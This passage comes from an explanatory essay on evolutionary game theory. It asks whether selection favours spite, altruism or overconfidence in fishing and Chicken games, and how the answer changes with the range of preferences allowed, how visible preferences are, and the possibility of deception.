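So far everything has come from one payoff function, in which substitution and harm always occur together. To separate them we need a more general result. Heifetz and colleagues prove one for any bias that a number can measure, including overconfidence as well as altruism and spite. At the equilibrium of two unbiased players, take three quantities:

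- the externality, ∂w/∂y;
- the cross-partial derivative, ∂²w/∂x∂y;
- the effect of the bias on its holder's marginal incentive to act.

Selection leads to a positive amount of the bias if their product is positive, and to a negative amount if it is negative.

The bias makes its holder do more or less. The cross-partial determines the direction in which the opponent reacts, and the externality determines whether that reaction helps or hurts the holder. Reversing the direction of any one of these effects reverses the result.

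Overconfidence is the simpler case. A fisher who overestimates the basic return to effort, m, always wants to work more, so the third quantity is positive in every game. In the quadratic game the other two quantities are kx and k, and their product, k²x, is positive whether k is positive or negative. So selection favours overconfident players with both substitutes and complements. In Heifetz and colleagues' formula, the stable amount of overestimation is k²m/(4 − 2k − k²), or 0.53 in the fishing game.

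With spite and altruism, the third quantity isn't fixed. An altruist does more of whatever helps the other player and less of whatever harms it. So the effect of α on the holder's incentive is the holder's externality on the other player, and in a symmetric game at a symmetric equilibrium that equals the other's externality on the holder. The externality therefore appears twice in the product:

(∂w/∂y)² × ∂²w/∂x∂y

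A square is never negative, so only the cross-partial can decide the sign. In the quadratic game one can write down the exact rate at which a player in a selfish population gains from raising α a little above zero:

(∂w/∂y)² · k/(4 − k²)

For the fishing game the externality is −2 and the rate is −0.53, which is the 0.005 per 0.01 mentioned earlier.

Heifetz and colleagues' example doesn't show the cancellation, because the two signs always change together in it. Their summary, altruism under positive externalities and spite under negative ones, would be a bad rule to apply elsewhere.

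A small change to the lake example reverses the sign of the externality without changing the cross-partial. Suppose that fishing also clears away weeds, and that each hour one person fishes is worth 5 to the neighbour in easier boating, however much the neighbour fishes. The payoff is now x(10 − y/2 − x) + 5y. Neither fisher controls the other's hours, so the new term doesn't change their incentives, and two selfish fishers still work 4 hours each. The cross-partial is still −1/2, but the externality at that point has gone from −2 to +3, so each fisher now benefits when the other fishes more.

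The stable weight is still −0.2, but spiteful fishers now work less, 3.75 hours instead of 4, to deny their neighbours the benefit of clear water. Each gets 35.16, while a selfish invader gets 35.06, so selection again favours spite. Everyone is again worse off than if all were selfish, when each would get 36. The result for overconfidence does change. The product of the three quantities is now negative, so selection favours fishers who underestimate what their work will bring them.

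The externality cancels in any smooth symmetric game, not just with this payoff function, because the argument about the opponent's best reply still holds with the externality in place of kx. If a symmetric stable weight exists and the players affect each other, that weight must equal the slope of the opponent's best reply. Bester and Güth had already found part of this for altruism. As 鵜野 explains, they show that when the externality and the cross-partial never change sign, selfishness can be stable only with substitutes and altruism only with complements. Their proof covers both positive and negative externalities but leaves open whether a stable weight exists.

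### Does selection actually get there?

If α* is evolutionarily stable, a population at α* would resist invaders, but a population that starts elsewhere may never reach it. Heifetz and colleagues criticize most earlier work for stopping at stability, and they prove a stronger result.

The model starts with a very large population that includes some people at every possible weight in a range. People meet at random, and weights that earn more on average spread at the expense of weights that earn less. The exact growth rates don't matter, as long as weights that earn more grow faster and the rates are bounded and change smoothly enough. Under the theorem's assumptions, practically the entire population ends up at a single weight, however people were initially distributed across the range.

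One of the theorem's two main assumptions is that the game has a single pure equilibrium for every pair of weights, which is not true of Chicken. The assumption holds if each player's subjective utility is strictly concave in its own action (a single smooth peak) and the slopes of the best replies are safely between −1 and 1.

The other assumption is that the types game is dominance solvable. A weight is dominated if some other weight earns more against every possible opponent. Dominated weights die out, and other weights may then become dominated because the opponents they did well against are gone. The game is dominance solvable if repeating this process leaves only one weight. Heifetz and colleagues show that this happens if the payoff in the types game is strictly concave in one's own weight and the best weight changes by less than one unit for each one-unit change in the opponent's weight.

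They confirm these conditions for spite and altruism in the quadratic game, with weights from −1 to 1 and k between −2/5 and 1/2, excluding zero. At k = 0 the players don't affect each other, so every weight leads to the same behaviour and selection can't favour one over another. The surviving weight is k/(2 − k), as expected.

The fishing example, with k = −1/2, is just outside that range. A weight of −0.2 is stable there by Possajennikov's result, but the convergence proof doesn't cover this case because the condition on the best weight fails. When the neighbour is about as altruistic as the allowed weights permit, the best weight changes by up to 4/3 of a unit for each unit of change in the neighbour's weight.

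That condition is sufficient, however, and not necessary. One can carry out the elimination by hand. With k = −1/2, the best weight against an opponent with weight β is

−0.75(1 + β) / (4 − 1.25(1 + β))

and a player's payoff falls steadily as its weight moves away from this value in either direction.

Whatever the opponent's weight, the best reply is between −1 and 0, so every altruist earns less than a selfish player would in its place, and altruists are eliminated first. Without them, the best weight is never below −0.27, which eliminates players with weights below that. Once all weights are between −0.27 and 0, the best weight is never above −0.18, which eliminates the selfish and nearly selfish players. The next round leaves weights from −0.21 to −0.18, and the range keeps shrinking towards −0.2. The types game is dominance solvable after all, so the general theorem applies to the lake.

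Selfish players survive the first rounds and outlast both the altruists and the very spiteful. Someone who looked at the population early on could easily conclude that selection was producing selfishness.

### The strange case of k above 2

Possajennikov's result also covers k above 2, where it seems to contradict the findings so far. Actions are complements, yet the stable weight, k/(2 − k), is negative. With k = 3, for example, it is −3.

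The gain from a little altruism is (∂w/∂y)² · k/(4 − k²), so its sign reverses when k is above 2 because the denominator becomes negative. Heifetz and colleagues' rule about the three quantities doesn't apply here, because it assumes best replies with slopes between −1 and 1, and a selfish player's best reply has slope k/2.

When the slope is above one, each player responds to a change in the other's action with a larger change. With k = 3 and m = 10, a selfish player's best reply is 5 hours plus one and a half times whatever the other does. If one works 10 hours, the other wants to work 20, and the first then wants to work 35. Their best replies cross only at −10 hours each, so if effort cannot be negative, two selfish players have no equilibrium. If the action can be negative, such as a position in a financial market, an equilibrium exists, but any departure from it grows.

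When the best-reply lines cross in this way, moving one player's line up moves the crossing point down. The same geometry produces Milchtaich's paradoxes, and it reverses the reaction that altruism depended on under complements.

This result deserves little weight, because at α = −3 the slope of each player's best reply is −3, so two players who adjusted to each other in turn would move further from the equilibrium each time. Possajennikov's claim that the preference is stable assumes that players who have it somehow coordinate on their equilibrium. It is hard to see how they would when k is between 2 and infinity. The rule that substitutes favour spite and complements favour altruism is safe as long as players don't react to each other more than one for one.

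### How much depends on the menu of preferences

The companion article by Heifetz and colleagues shows that some degree of almost any bias is profitable in almost every smooth game. It concludes that in these games, no process that rewards material success can end with a population of purely selfish players, because a player with a small bias can do better than a selfish one. The result holds for any finite number of players. It doesn't cover games in which players choose from a short list of pure actions, or infinitely repeated games, which usually have too many equilibria close together to say how a small bias would change the outcome.

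What replaces selfishness depends on the sign of the cross-partial and on which preferences are allowed to compete. The models in this section represent a preference by a single number, α. This is convenient, but as we saw, Bester and Güth get a different answer by cutting off the range of α at zero. Herold and Kuzmics, who subtitled an earlier version of their paper "Almost anything is stable", argue that an evolutionary analysis should allow every possible preference unless there is a good reason, such as a biological constraint, to exclude some.

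Allowing a wider range of preferences particularly threatens the spiteful population, because that population is inefficient. Heifetz and colleagues mention a result by Dekel and co-authors, who allow all preferences over outcomes: if players can see each other's preferences, a population can be stable only if it is efficient. In the lake example, a mutant that is indifferent between all outcomes, and so willing to work any number of hours, could destabilize the spiteful population. Against residents with α = −0.2, it can work 4.17 hours as they do and get the same 15.63. When two such mutants meet, they can work 3.33 hours and get 16.67 each. Mutants and residents do equally well against residents, so the tie-break compares how they do against mutants. The residents lose this comparison, because a resident gets 15.63 against a mutant, while another mutant gets 16.67.

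This depends on the indifferent mutants settling on the helpful equilibrium, one of many open to them, and it is fair to doubt that real agents would. I would treat it as a reason for caution about α*, not as a refutation. The case for mild spite is solid if agents can differ only in how much they care about each other's payoffs, but spite is much less secure if they can also recognise their own kind and cooperate with it.

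*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* challenges a different restriction, the assumption that agents always play a best response given their preferences and beliefs. Suppose some fishers care about nobody's payoff, including their own, and always work 4.17 hours. Among residents with α = −0.2, such a fisher gets 15.63, the same as everyone else, and this time the tie-break doesn't separate them either, so these fishers can become common by chance. But spite is useless against someone who never reacts. A selfish fisher gets 15.67 against a neighbour who always works 4.17 hours, slightly more than a spiteful one. Once such neighbours make up about half of the lake's fishers, selfish fishers can invade again.

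## Does the result hold in Chicken?

The theorem from the last section doesn't cover Chicken, the game Macé and colleagues use to illustrate their claim, because Chicken has three equilibria instead of one and a driver's payoff is linear in its own probability of daring, with no smooth peak.

Selection can still produce spiteful drivers. A lot of spite helps its holder in Chicken, while a little can hurt, depending on which equilibrium the drivers play; in the fishing game, a little helps and a lot hurts. Unless a source is named, the figures below are original calculations from the payoffs used so far: 4 for daring alone, 3 each if both swerve, 1 for swerving alone and 0 for a crash.

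### Two thresholds

A driver with weight α values the outcome at 4 + α if it alone dares, 3 + 3α if both swerve, 1 + 4α if it alone swerves, and 0 if they crash. Its gain from daring is therefore 1 − 2α against a driver who swerves and −(1 + 4α) against one who dares.

If α is below −1/4, both gains are positive, so daring is dominant, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other driver does. If α is above 1/2, both gains are negative, so swerving is dominant. Drivers with α between these values want to do the opposite of what the other driver does, as selfish drivers do.

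Each threshold is the rate at which a driver trades its own payoff against the other driver's. If the other driver dares, swerving rather than crashing raises a driver's own payoff by 1 and the other's by 4. A driver gives up that 1 only if it values each unit of the other's loss at more than a quarter of a unit of its own gain. The upper threshold works the same way, since swerving when the other driver also swerves lowers a driver's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2.

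The worse the crash, the more spiteful a driver must be to dare when the other driver dares. If each driver got −10 from a crash instead of 0, swerving would raise the driver's payoff by 11 and the other's by 14, and the threshold would move from −0.25 to −0.79. But the threshold can never reach −1, because the other driver always benefits more from the swerve. A driver with α = −1, who only wants to beat the other, will therefore dare no matter how bad the crash is.

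### A little spite makes the opponent bolder

Suppose both drivers are between the thresholds and play the mixed equilibrium. Each must then be indifferent between daring and swerving. If the opponent dares with probability q, a driver with weight α is indifferent when

(1 − q)(1 − 2α) = q(1 + 4α)

so the opponent's odds of daring are (1 − 2α)/(1 + 4α). They depend on the driver's preferences and not on the opponent's own.

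The table gives the result against a selfish opponent. The first and last rows are outside the thresholds, where the driver has a dominant action and the opponent responds to it.

| Driver's α | Opponent's chance of daring | Driver's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **−0.3** | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| **−0.2** | 0.88 | 0.88 | 2 |
| **−0.1** | 0.67 | 1.5 | 2 |
| **0** | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| **+0.2** | 0.25 | 2.75 | 2 |
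| **+0.4** | 0.07 | 3.29 | 2 |
| **+0.6** | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Mild spite has the opposite of its usual effect. A driver with α = −0.1 finds daring more attractive than a selfish driver does, so it stays undecided only if the danger of a crash is greater. The opponent therefore dares two thirds of the time instead of half, and the spiteful driver's payoff falls from 2 to 1.5. A mild altruist is more reluctant to dare, so it stays undecided only if its opponent dares less often. With α = 0.2, the altruist gets 2.75, more than its selfish opponent gets. In the fishing game and its complementary version, the more altruistic of two players always got less.

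The last section's formula for the gain from a little altruism, (∂w/∂y)² · k/(4 − k²), also gives this reversal. The 4 is the square of the payoff's second derivative in one's own action, which is −2 in the fishing game. In Chicken that derivative is zero, so the 4 becomes 0. At the coin-tossing equilibrium, the externality ∂w/∂y is −3 and the cross-partial k is −2, so the gain is 9 × (−2)/(0 − 4), or 4.5 per unit of α. A selfish driver gains about 0.045 by becoming 0.01 more altruistic.

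The result has the same cause as the strange one for k above 2, where players react to each other more than one for one. A selfish driver's best reply changes suddenly, and strategic substitution isn't enough to make spite advantageous when reactions are this sharp.

### Strong spite as a commitment

The effect changes suddenly at α = −1/4. A driver below that threshold will dare whatever the other driver does, so a selfish opponent who knows this swerves, and the spiteful driver gets 4, the best payoff in the game. Spite now commits the driver to daring, just as a bet commits Schelling's house buyer to paying no more than a set price.

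Two such drivers always crash. With strongly spiteful and selfish drivers only, and coin-tossing between selfish ones, the types game has these payoffs to the row player:

| | Strongly spiteful | Selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Strongly spiteful** | 0 | 4 |
| **Selfish** | 1 | 2 |

The payoffs to the two temperaments also form a game of Chicken. If a share s of the population is strongly spiteful, spiteful drivers earn 4(1 − s) on average and selfish ones earn 2 − s. These payoffs are equal when s is 2/3. If either type exceeds its share in that mixture, it earns less than the other, so selection returns the population to the mixture.

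Everybody then averages a payoff of 4/3, a third less than in a purely selfish population. About 47% of meetings end in a crash, compared with 25% before. In the fishing game, with k = −1/2, selection for spite lowered the population's payoff by only about 2%.

Spite may need a large mutation to evolve in Chicken. Among selfish residents, who earn 2, a driver with α = −0.1 earns 1.5 and dies out before its descendants can become more spiteful. Only a mutant that passes −1/4 in one step can invade. In the public-goods game in Akdeniz and van Veelen's appendix, slightly spiteful mutants can invade, so spite can grow in small steps, down to α = −1/5. In Chicken with mixed play, selection on small mutations leads towards altruism instead.

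### Altruists replace the selfish

Now add altruists whose α is just below 1/2. When two of them meet, each swerves almost every time, because the smallest risk of a crash is enough to keep the other from daring. Their payoffs are therefore close to 3. The table rounds them to the values they approach as α nears the threshold:

| | Strongly spiteful | Selfish | Nearly 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strongly spiteful** | 0 | 4 | 4 |
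| **Selfish** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Nearly 1/2** | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |

The altruists do as well as selfish drivers against the strongly spiteful and better against everyone else, so they displace the selfish drivers. An altruist who meets a selfish driver still dares half the time, and the selfish driver almost always swerves, so the altruist gets 3.5.

The remaining population is half strongly spiteful and half mildly altruistic. Spiteful drivers get an average payoff of 4 × ½ = 2, and altruists get (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Selfish drivers who return average only 1.5. A driver with α = −0.1 averages about 1.33, and one with α above 1/2 averages 1, because the altruists dare against anyone who is certain to swerve.

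This population gets the same results in Chicken as a population of selfish drivers who each toss a coin to decide whether to swerve. A quarter of meetings end in a crash, in half only one driver swerves, and in a quarter both do. The average payoff is again 2. But each driver's move is now fixed at birth instead of decided by a coin toss.

When a crash is worse, fewer drivers are of the strongly spiteful type that always dares. If the payoff from a crash is −10, their share falls from a half to one in twelve, which is also how often a selfish driver would dare in that game.

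No single preference could replace this mixture. In *Learning and Evolution in Games and Oligopoly Models* (2000), Possajennikov, who found the stable weight for the fishing game, considers every possible preference over the outcomes of symmetric two-by-two games, including a liking for doing what the other player does. In chicken-type games, no preference is stable when everybody has it. Drivers who dare can invade a population that always swerves, and vice versa. Drivers who randomize get less than some combination of pure strategies would give them, and a mutant with suitable preferences can secure a better combination. Possajennikov concludes that the population must either settle on several preferences or keep changing.

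His analysis includes drivers who are indifferent between all outcomes. He assumes that a benevolent planner, or "mother of the player", picks the equilibrium that is best for them. Indifferent drivers could then invade the half-spiteful, half-altruistic population by swerving against spiteful drivers and daring against altruists, for an average payoff of 2.5. They would replace the altruists, but half the population would still be strongly spiteful. This is because a driver who is certain to dare gets 4 against an indifferent driver, whose planner can do no better than tell it to swerve.

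### Evolution with the spiteful left out

Salahshour and Couzin (2025) reach a much more optimistic conclusion in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*. They simulate the evolution of preferences in several two-player games, including Snowdrift, another name for Chicken, where cooperating means swerving.

Their agents maximise (1 − δ) times their own payoff plus δ times the other's, so α is δ/(1 − δ). The weight δ runs from 0 (selfish) to 1 (caring only about the other). In the main version, 10,000 agents meet in random pairs. They know each other's weights and play the mixed equilibrium of the game as they see it, if there is one. Agents with higher material payoffs have more offspring. Offspring inherit their parent's δ, except that about one in a thousand gets a new value drawn at random between 0 and 1. Every simulation starts with all agents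 selfish.

In Snowdrift, the population evolves to the border of unconditional cooperation. If T is the payoff from daring alone, R from mutual swerving and S from swerving alone, the border is at

δ = (T − R)/(T − S)

For payoffs of 4, 3 and 1, the border is at δ = 1/3, which corresponds to α = 1/2, the upper threshold from before. Salahshour and Couzin explain that agents with a lower δ lose payoff in confrontations, while selfish agents exploit those with a higher δ. They call the survivors marginally unconditional cooperators. Strictly, the survivors should be just below the border, because others would dare against anyone above it.

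This is the same altruist who displaced the selfish in the previous calculation. It takes over the whole population in their model because the model allows no δ below zero. In one case they simulate, with T = 5, R = 4, S = 1 and 0 for a crash, the marginal altruists get nearly 4 from each other. A strongly spiteful mutant, which here means α below −1/5, would get nearly 5 from them and spread. If reproduction followed average payoffs, the mutants would stop spreading at half the population, and the average payoff would drop from nearly 4 to 2.5.

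Salahshour and Couzin have therefore shown that altruism can beat selfishness in Snowdrift, but not that it can beat spite. As with Bester and Güth's fishers, the result depends on the lower limit of zero, which here excludes the only drivers who can exploit marginal altruists. So Salahshour and Couzin go too far when they claim in their abstract that evolved altruists solve all the known strategic problems of two-person, two-strategy games.

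### Who yields?

All of this assumed that drivers between the two thresholds mix. That is natural for two drivers with identical preferences, since nothing distinguishes the one who should dare from the one who should swerve. Possajennikov gives this argument and admits that it doesn't apply to drivers with different preferences. He assumes that they mix too, so that a tiny difference in preferences doesn't cause a jump in behaviour.

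A mixed equilibrium between two particular drivers is fragile. If one dares slightly more often than the equilibrium rate, the other does best to always swerve. The first then does best to always dare, and they end up at a pure equilibrium. If the drivers can see that one of them is more spiteful, that difference gives them an obvious way to settle who dares and who swerves.

Suppose first that the drivers settle on a pure equilibrium by chance, with each equally likely to be the one who dares. Any two drivers whose weights lie between the thresholds then average 2.5 each, so mild spite no longer hurts a driver and mild altruism no longer helps. A strongly spiteful driver still gets 4 against any of them. Strong spite therefore spreads until 60% of the population has it, and everyone then averages 1.6.

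Now suppose that the more spiteful driver dares. In a selfish population, a driver with α = −0.01 gets 4 against everyone it meets, so it spreads. The selfish drivers have to yield to it, and they die out. A driver with α = −0.02 can then spread in the same way. The population's average payoff doesn't fall at first, because drivers with equal weights still average 2.5. But once mutants' weights fall below −1/4, they stop yielding to each other. The population ends up 60% strongly spiteful, with the rest just above −1/4, and again averages 1.6. A selfish driver who returned would get 1 against everyone.

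| How unlike drivers settle | With only selfish and strongly spiteful drivers | With every α available |
|---|---|---|
| **Both mix** | 67% strongly spiteful; average 1.33 | 50% strongly spiteful, 50% just below +1/2; average 2 |
| **One dares, by chance** | 60% strongly spiteful; average 1.6 | 60% strongly spiteful, 40% between −1/4 and +1/2; average 1.6 |
| **The more spiteful dares** | 60% strongly spiteful; average 1.6 | 60% strongly spiteful, 40% just above −1/4; average 1.6 |

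(Drivers with the same weight, if it is between the thresholds, mix in the first row and take roles by chance in the other two.)

Strong spite therefore survives under all three rules. Whether mild spite survives depends on the rule, and this determines whether there is a gradual path from selfishness to strong spite.

The third rule follows from a standard criterion, risk dominance, so there is a reason to use it besides the fact that it makes spite win. Of two pure equilibria, the risk-dominant one is the safer bet when players are unsure which one the other has in mind. It is the equilibrium with the larger product of the losses each player would suffer by departing from it alone. For example, suppose a driver with α = −0.1 meets a selfish one. If the spiteful driver dares, it would lose 1.2 by switching and the selfish one would lose 1, for a product of 1.2. If the selfish driver dares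 instead, the losses are 0.6 and 1, for a product of 0.6. In general, for any two drivers between the thresholds, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one in which the more spiteful driver dares.

Salahshour and Couzin also tried pure equilibria in Snowdrift, including the risk-dominant one, and the marginal altruists no longer took over. The population instead consisted of what they call conditional defectors, who dare if the other player swerves and swerve if the other dares. Pairs avoid crashes but also stop swerving together, so with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 they would average 2.5 instead of nearly 3. The success of altruism therefore depends on mixed play even without spiteful competitors.

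Other simulations lead to a less friendly population. In Possajennikov's (2002) *Cooperative prisoners and aggressive chickens*, players learn how to act given their preferences, while evolution changes which preferences are common. When players know each other's preferences in Chicken, only "hawkish" and selfish preferences survive. The abstract of *Cooperation and Competition* describes the same kind of simulation in Hawk-Dove, another name for Chicken, and reports that the resulting play includes no mutual restraint.

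In Chicken, the second row of the table would be a population that is 60% strongly spiteful and 40% selfish. There, 36% of meetings end in a crash, and in every other meeting one driver yields. Possajennikov also reports that play was as efficient as the symmetric equilibrium. The calculation gives that equality if two swervers together get exactly as much as a darer and a swerver. Here two swervers get 6 between them, while a darer and a swerver get 5. Since the two drivers never both swerve in this population, the average payoff is 1.6, compared with 2 in the symmetric equilibrium.

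Theorists have not agreed on a rule for choosing the equilibrium. Heifetz and colleagues note that a change in preferences can affect payoffs differently in different equilibria, so a prediction for games like Chicken would need either a theory of which equilibrium players select or a model that generates the selection itself. *Equilibrium selection and the dynamic evolution of preferences* (Norman, 2012) assumes that some selection rule exists and models how preferences evolve under it. In the static analysis, stable populations must be efficient, but Norman finds that the dynamic outcome is indeterminate unless one specifies the rule.

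Learning models also leave the question open. Arigapudi and Heller, in *Stable mixing in Hawk–Dove Games under best experienced payoff dynamics*, cite earlier work showing that players from two separate populations reach a pure equilibrium from almost any starting point, which favours pure play between drivers who can tell themselves apart. But they find that mixing can be stable if agents occasionally revise their actions based on a few trials.

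When drivers can see each other's preferences and those preferences differ, the pure equilibria seem more plausible, and the strongest argument favors the one in which the more spiteful driver dares. In that equilibrium, the original claim about strategic substitution holds in Chicken, more strongly than in the lake. If the drivers mix, the claim holds only when spite is strong enough to make daring dominant.

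### Spite or stubbornness?

In the fishing game, selection favours one weight, and a fisher who is too spiteful does worse by overworking. In Chicken, drivers with α = −0.3, −1 and −100 all dare every time and get the same payoffs, so selection doesn't favour one level of spite over another once both are past the threshold. Random mutation could make a population far more spiteful than it needed to be, with no effect until its members faced some other game.

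Selection in Chicken also doesn't favor spite over other reasons to dare, because the game rewards reliable daring whatever its cause. A driver who loves danger, or who wrongly believes that crashes are harmless, commits itself just as well as a spiteful one. So does a driver with no preferences that always dares, like the fixed strategies in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*.

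Bargaining resembles Chicken in that each side wants the other to give way and both lose if neither does. *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* (Heifetz and Segev, 2004) models individuals who differ in inherent toughness and meet at random to bargain. An opponent who can see this toughness adjusts to it, which may leave the tough bargainer materially better off. For one class of bargaining procedures, they find that the population eventually consists of people with some moderate degree of toughness.

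The work on bargaining starts from evidence that people overvalue what they own and judge disputes in their own favour. Neither bias requires a wish to harm the other side. The moderate result is closer to the lake example than to Chicken, perhaps because a bargainer can be slightly tougher and ask for slightly more, while a driver can only drive straight or swerve.

But moderation is not guaranteed in bargaining. In *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, Poulsen (2003) studies a two-stage version of the Nash demand game, in which two players each claim part of a sum and get nothing if their claims together exceed it. Tough behaviour survives selection in this version, and almost the entire sum may be wasted. In the ultimatum game, however, Poulsen finds that selection eliminates tough responders if proposers cannot directly observe the responders' commitment to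 rejecting low offers.

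## What if others cannot see the preference, or ignore it?

Spiteful fishers and drivers are vulnerable to the same problem as Poulsen's tough responders, since spite has so far benefited them only because the other side knew about it and gave way.

### Hidden spite

Suppose fishers meet at random in a very large population and cannot see each other's preferences, only how common each preference is. A fisher then has to choose hours based on what neighbours do on average. If neighbours work A hours on average, a fisher who works x hours gets an average of x(10 − A/2 − x). The best choice is 5 − A/4, and working d hours more or less than that reduces the fisher's average by exactly d². Only selfish fishers make the best choice, so they earn more than spiteful ones whatever the mix of preferences.

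For example, if 10% of the population has α = −1/2, these spiteful fishers work 4.49 hours and get 15.66, while selfish fishers work 3.99 hours and get 15.92. The selfish fishers have cut their hours a little because the average neighbour now works more. But they do so against everyone they meet, which helps other selfish fishers as much as spiteful ones.

Spite also does not persist where it is already common. If everybody has α = −0.2 and works 4.17 hours, a selfish newcomer whose preference is hidden works 3.96 hours and gets 15.67, more than the residents' 15.63. With visible preferences, the newcomer got only 15.58, because its neighbours could see that it would cut its hours, so they worked longer.

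As Heifetz and colleagues note, several economists have shown that selfishness is stable when nobody can see preferences, including Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), Ely and Yilankaya (2001), and Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007). The general proof also has to cover games that, unlike the lake, have several equilibria, where even a few mutants might tip the residents into different behaviour. Alger explains why this doesn't help the mutants if payoffs and preferences are continuous and players choose from a continuous range of strategies. When mutants are rare enough, whatever the residents do is close to something they could have done in equilibrium without mutants. In that equilibrium, selfish residents were already making the best reply for their own material payoff, so a mutant who does anything that isn't a best reply earns less.

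Alger and Weibull report a result from Dekel and co-authors that, in games with few actions, a stable population must play a symmetric Nash equilibrium of the material game. This restricts what people do but not what they want. In Chicken, a population in equilibrium dares half the time overall. A spiteful driver whose preference is hidden always dares against this population and earns 2 on average, the same as everyone else, so selection neither favours nor removes this driver. Spiteful drivers push the rate of daring above one half only when they exceed half the population, and drivers who swerve then earn more.

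### Spite that shows some of the time

Heifetz and colleagues also study the middle ground. In their model both players see each other's preferences in a share s of encounters, and neither does in the rest. They solve it for over-optimism, the bias of a fisher who overestimates the basic return m, and not for spite. In the notation of the quadratic game, the population converges to an overestimate of

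2sk²m / (8 − 4k − 2k² + (1 − s)k³)

If players interact at all (k is not zero), this shrinks as s falls but disappears only when s is zero. The formula is the same if preferences are always visible but players spend a share 1 − s of their time on a task where nobody else's effort matters, because optimism is equally useless when others can't see it and when their effort doesn't matter.

One can do the same calculation for spite in the fishing game. In hidden encounters a spiteful fisher bears the direct cost of spite, and the neighbour doesn't react. Balancing this cost against the net gain in the visible encounters gives a stable weight of

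α = sB / (1 − (1 − s)B²)

where B is the slope of the neighbour's best reply, k(1 + α)/2. When s is 1 this is the earlier result, that the stable weight equals the slope. Since B² is small, the stable weight is roughly the slope multiplied by the share of encounters in which the spite shows.

| Share of encounters with visible preferences | Stable overestimate of m | Stable α |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 0.53 | −0.20 |
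| **50%** | 0.26 | −0.11 |
| **10%** | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| **0%** | 0 | 0 |

A little visibility is enough for some spite to survive, but in the lake that spite is very weak. A fisher with α = −0.03 would give up one fish only if it made the neighbour lose more than thirty.

In Chicken, partial visibility protects people much less. Consider a population of selfish and strongly spiteful drivers in which selfish drivers who recognise each other toss coins. While the spiteful make up no more than half the population, they lose nothing when hidden and gain whenever a selfish driver recognises them and swerves, so they spread even if they are seldom recognised. The population settles when a share (1 + s)/(2 + s) is strongly spiteful, where s is the share of encounters in which preferences show. That is 67% if preferences always show and 52% if they show in one encounter out of ten.

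### Learning from behaviour

A fisher doesn't have to see its neighbour's preference if it can watch what the neighbour does. Heifetz and colleagues point out that when an encounter lasts several rounds, players who reply to each other's last move will reach the equilibrium, provided their best replies have slopes between −1 and 1. If learning is much faster than evolution, selection then acts on nearly the same payoffs as if preferences had been visible from the start.

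In the lake this takes a few days. Suppose a fisher with α = −1/2 and a selfish neighbour both start at 4 hours, and each responds every day to the other's hours from the day before. The spiteful fisher works 4.5 hours on the second day, the neighbour drops to 3.875 on the third, and the spiteful fisher rises to 4.516 on the fourth. Both are then within a few thousandths of an hour of the equilibrium, and the neighbour has not needed to know why the other fisher works so much.

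Biologists have built models of negotiation that work this way. Alger describes models in which each individual inherits a rule for responding to the other's last action, a fixed amount minus some fraction of what the other did. She shows that such a rule can match the best reply of someone with a given α. A selfish fisher works 5 hours minus a quarter of the neighbour's hours, and a spiteful one with α = −0.2 works 5 minus a fifth. An observer would see only that the spiteful fisher cuts back less when the neighbour works more.

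Repeated play has two limits as a substitute for visibility. First, the same two people have to meet often enough to learn, which they don't if every encounter is short and with a stranger. Second, spite has an advantage over selfish players who respond to yesterday's catch, but not over those who think ahead. A selfish fisher who notices that the neighbour adjusts can work 4.29 hours every day until the neighbour settles at 3.93, and collect 16.07, which is as much as any degree of spite could have earned against that neighbour. Economists call this strategic teaching.

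### Faking it

Once others respond to signs of spite, a player does better by showing those signs without being spiteful, like the fisher who turned selfish at the last moment. If looking spiteful doesn't lower a player's payoff, fakers spread. Heifetz and colleagues accept the conclusion, which they credit to Acemoglu and Yildiz, that opponents ignore such a signal and play returns to the equilibrium of selfish players.

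They answer that faking some signals has disadvantages. They use Frank's example of blushing after a lie. A mutant with conscious control of such reactions could lie without being caught, but it might also react more slowly to predators and enemies, because the same automatic system controls blushing and responses to danger.

Their model lets each player display any degree of bias, but lowers the player's payoff by c times the square of the gap between the displayed bias and the true one. The bias is again over-optimism. With the fishing game's numbers and c = 1/4, the population ends up overestimating m by 0.26 and displaying an overestimate of 0.53. Everyone knows that the others exaggerate and discounts what they see. A fisher who stopped exaggerating would therefore seem less biased than it is, so nobody stops.

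The true bias in this model is the same as it would be if preferences were visible in a share 4c/(1 + 4c) of encounters. A signal with c = 1/4 therefore has the same effect as seeing the true preference half the time. As faking becomes free, both this share and the true bias go to zero.

### When the ability to deceive evolves too

In all these models the modeller decides how visible preferences are. In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin 2019), visibility depends on traits that evolve by selection. Each agent inherits a preference and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels reduce fitness more. When two agents of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. If it succeeds, it learns the other's preferences and can make the other believe anything about what it will do. The victim then best-responds to this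 false belief. Without deception, the agents see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium.

They find that in almost all games with a finite list of actions, a population can be stable only if it plays efficiently, meaning that no other pair of actions gives the two players a larger total payoff. Easy deception therefore does not generally bring back selfish play the way free signals do. Everyone in a stable population also has the lowest level of sophistication. An arms race between deceivers is either temporary or limited to special games such as Rock-Paper-Scissors, where different levels of sophistication can coexist.

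Efficiency is necessary for stability but not sufficient. Heller and Mohlin define the effective cost of deception as the smallest ratio, across the higher levels, of a level's cost to its chance of deceiving someone at the lowest level. If the game has an action that can punish a cheat, efficient play is stable exactly when this cost is larger than what a player could gain by deviating.

In Chicken the efficient outcome is for both drivers to swerve, and a driver who dares instead gains 1. Daring is also the punishment, since nobody gets more than 1 against a driver who dares. So mutual swerving can be stable if the effective cost of deception is more than 1. If some higher level costs 0.3 and deceives beginners half the time, the effective cost is at most 0.6, and no population is stable at all. In neither case does Chicken have a stable population in which spiteful drivers crash into each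 other. (Possajennikov, who had a different rule for what indifferent drivers do, found no single stable preference in Chicken even without deception.)

This counts against spite, but it results from the model's assumption that two agents of the same level always see each other's preferences, not from deception. The assumption holds however easy it is to deceive a lower-level agent. It gives mutants a reliable way to recognise their own kind, and Heller and Mohlin stress how much depends on it.

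### The secret handshake

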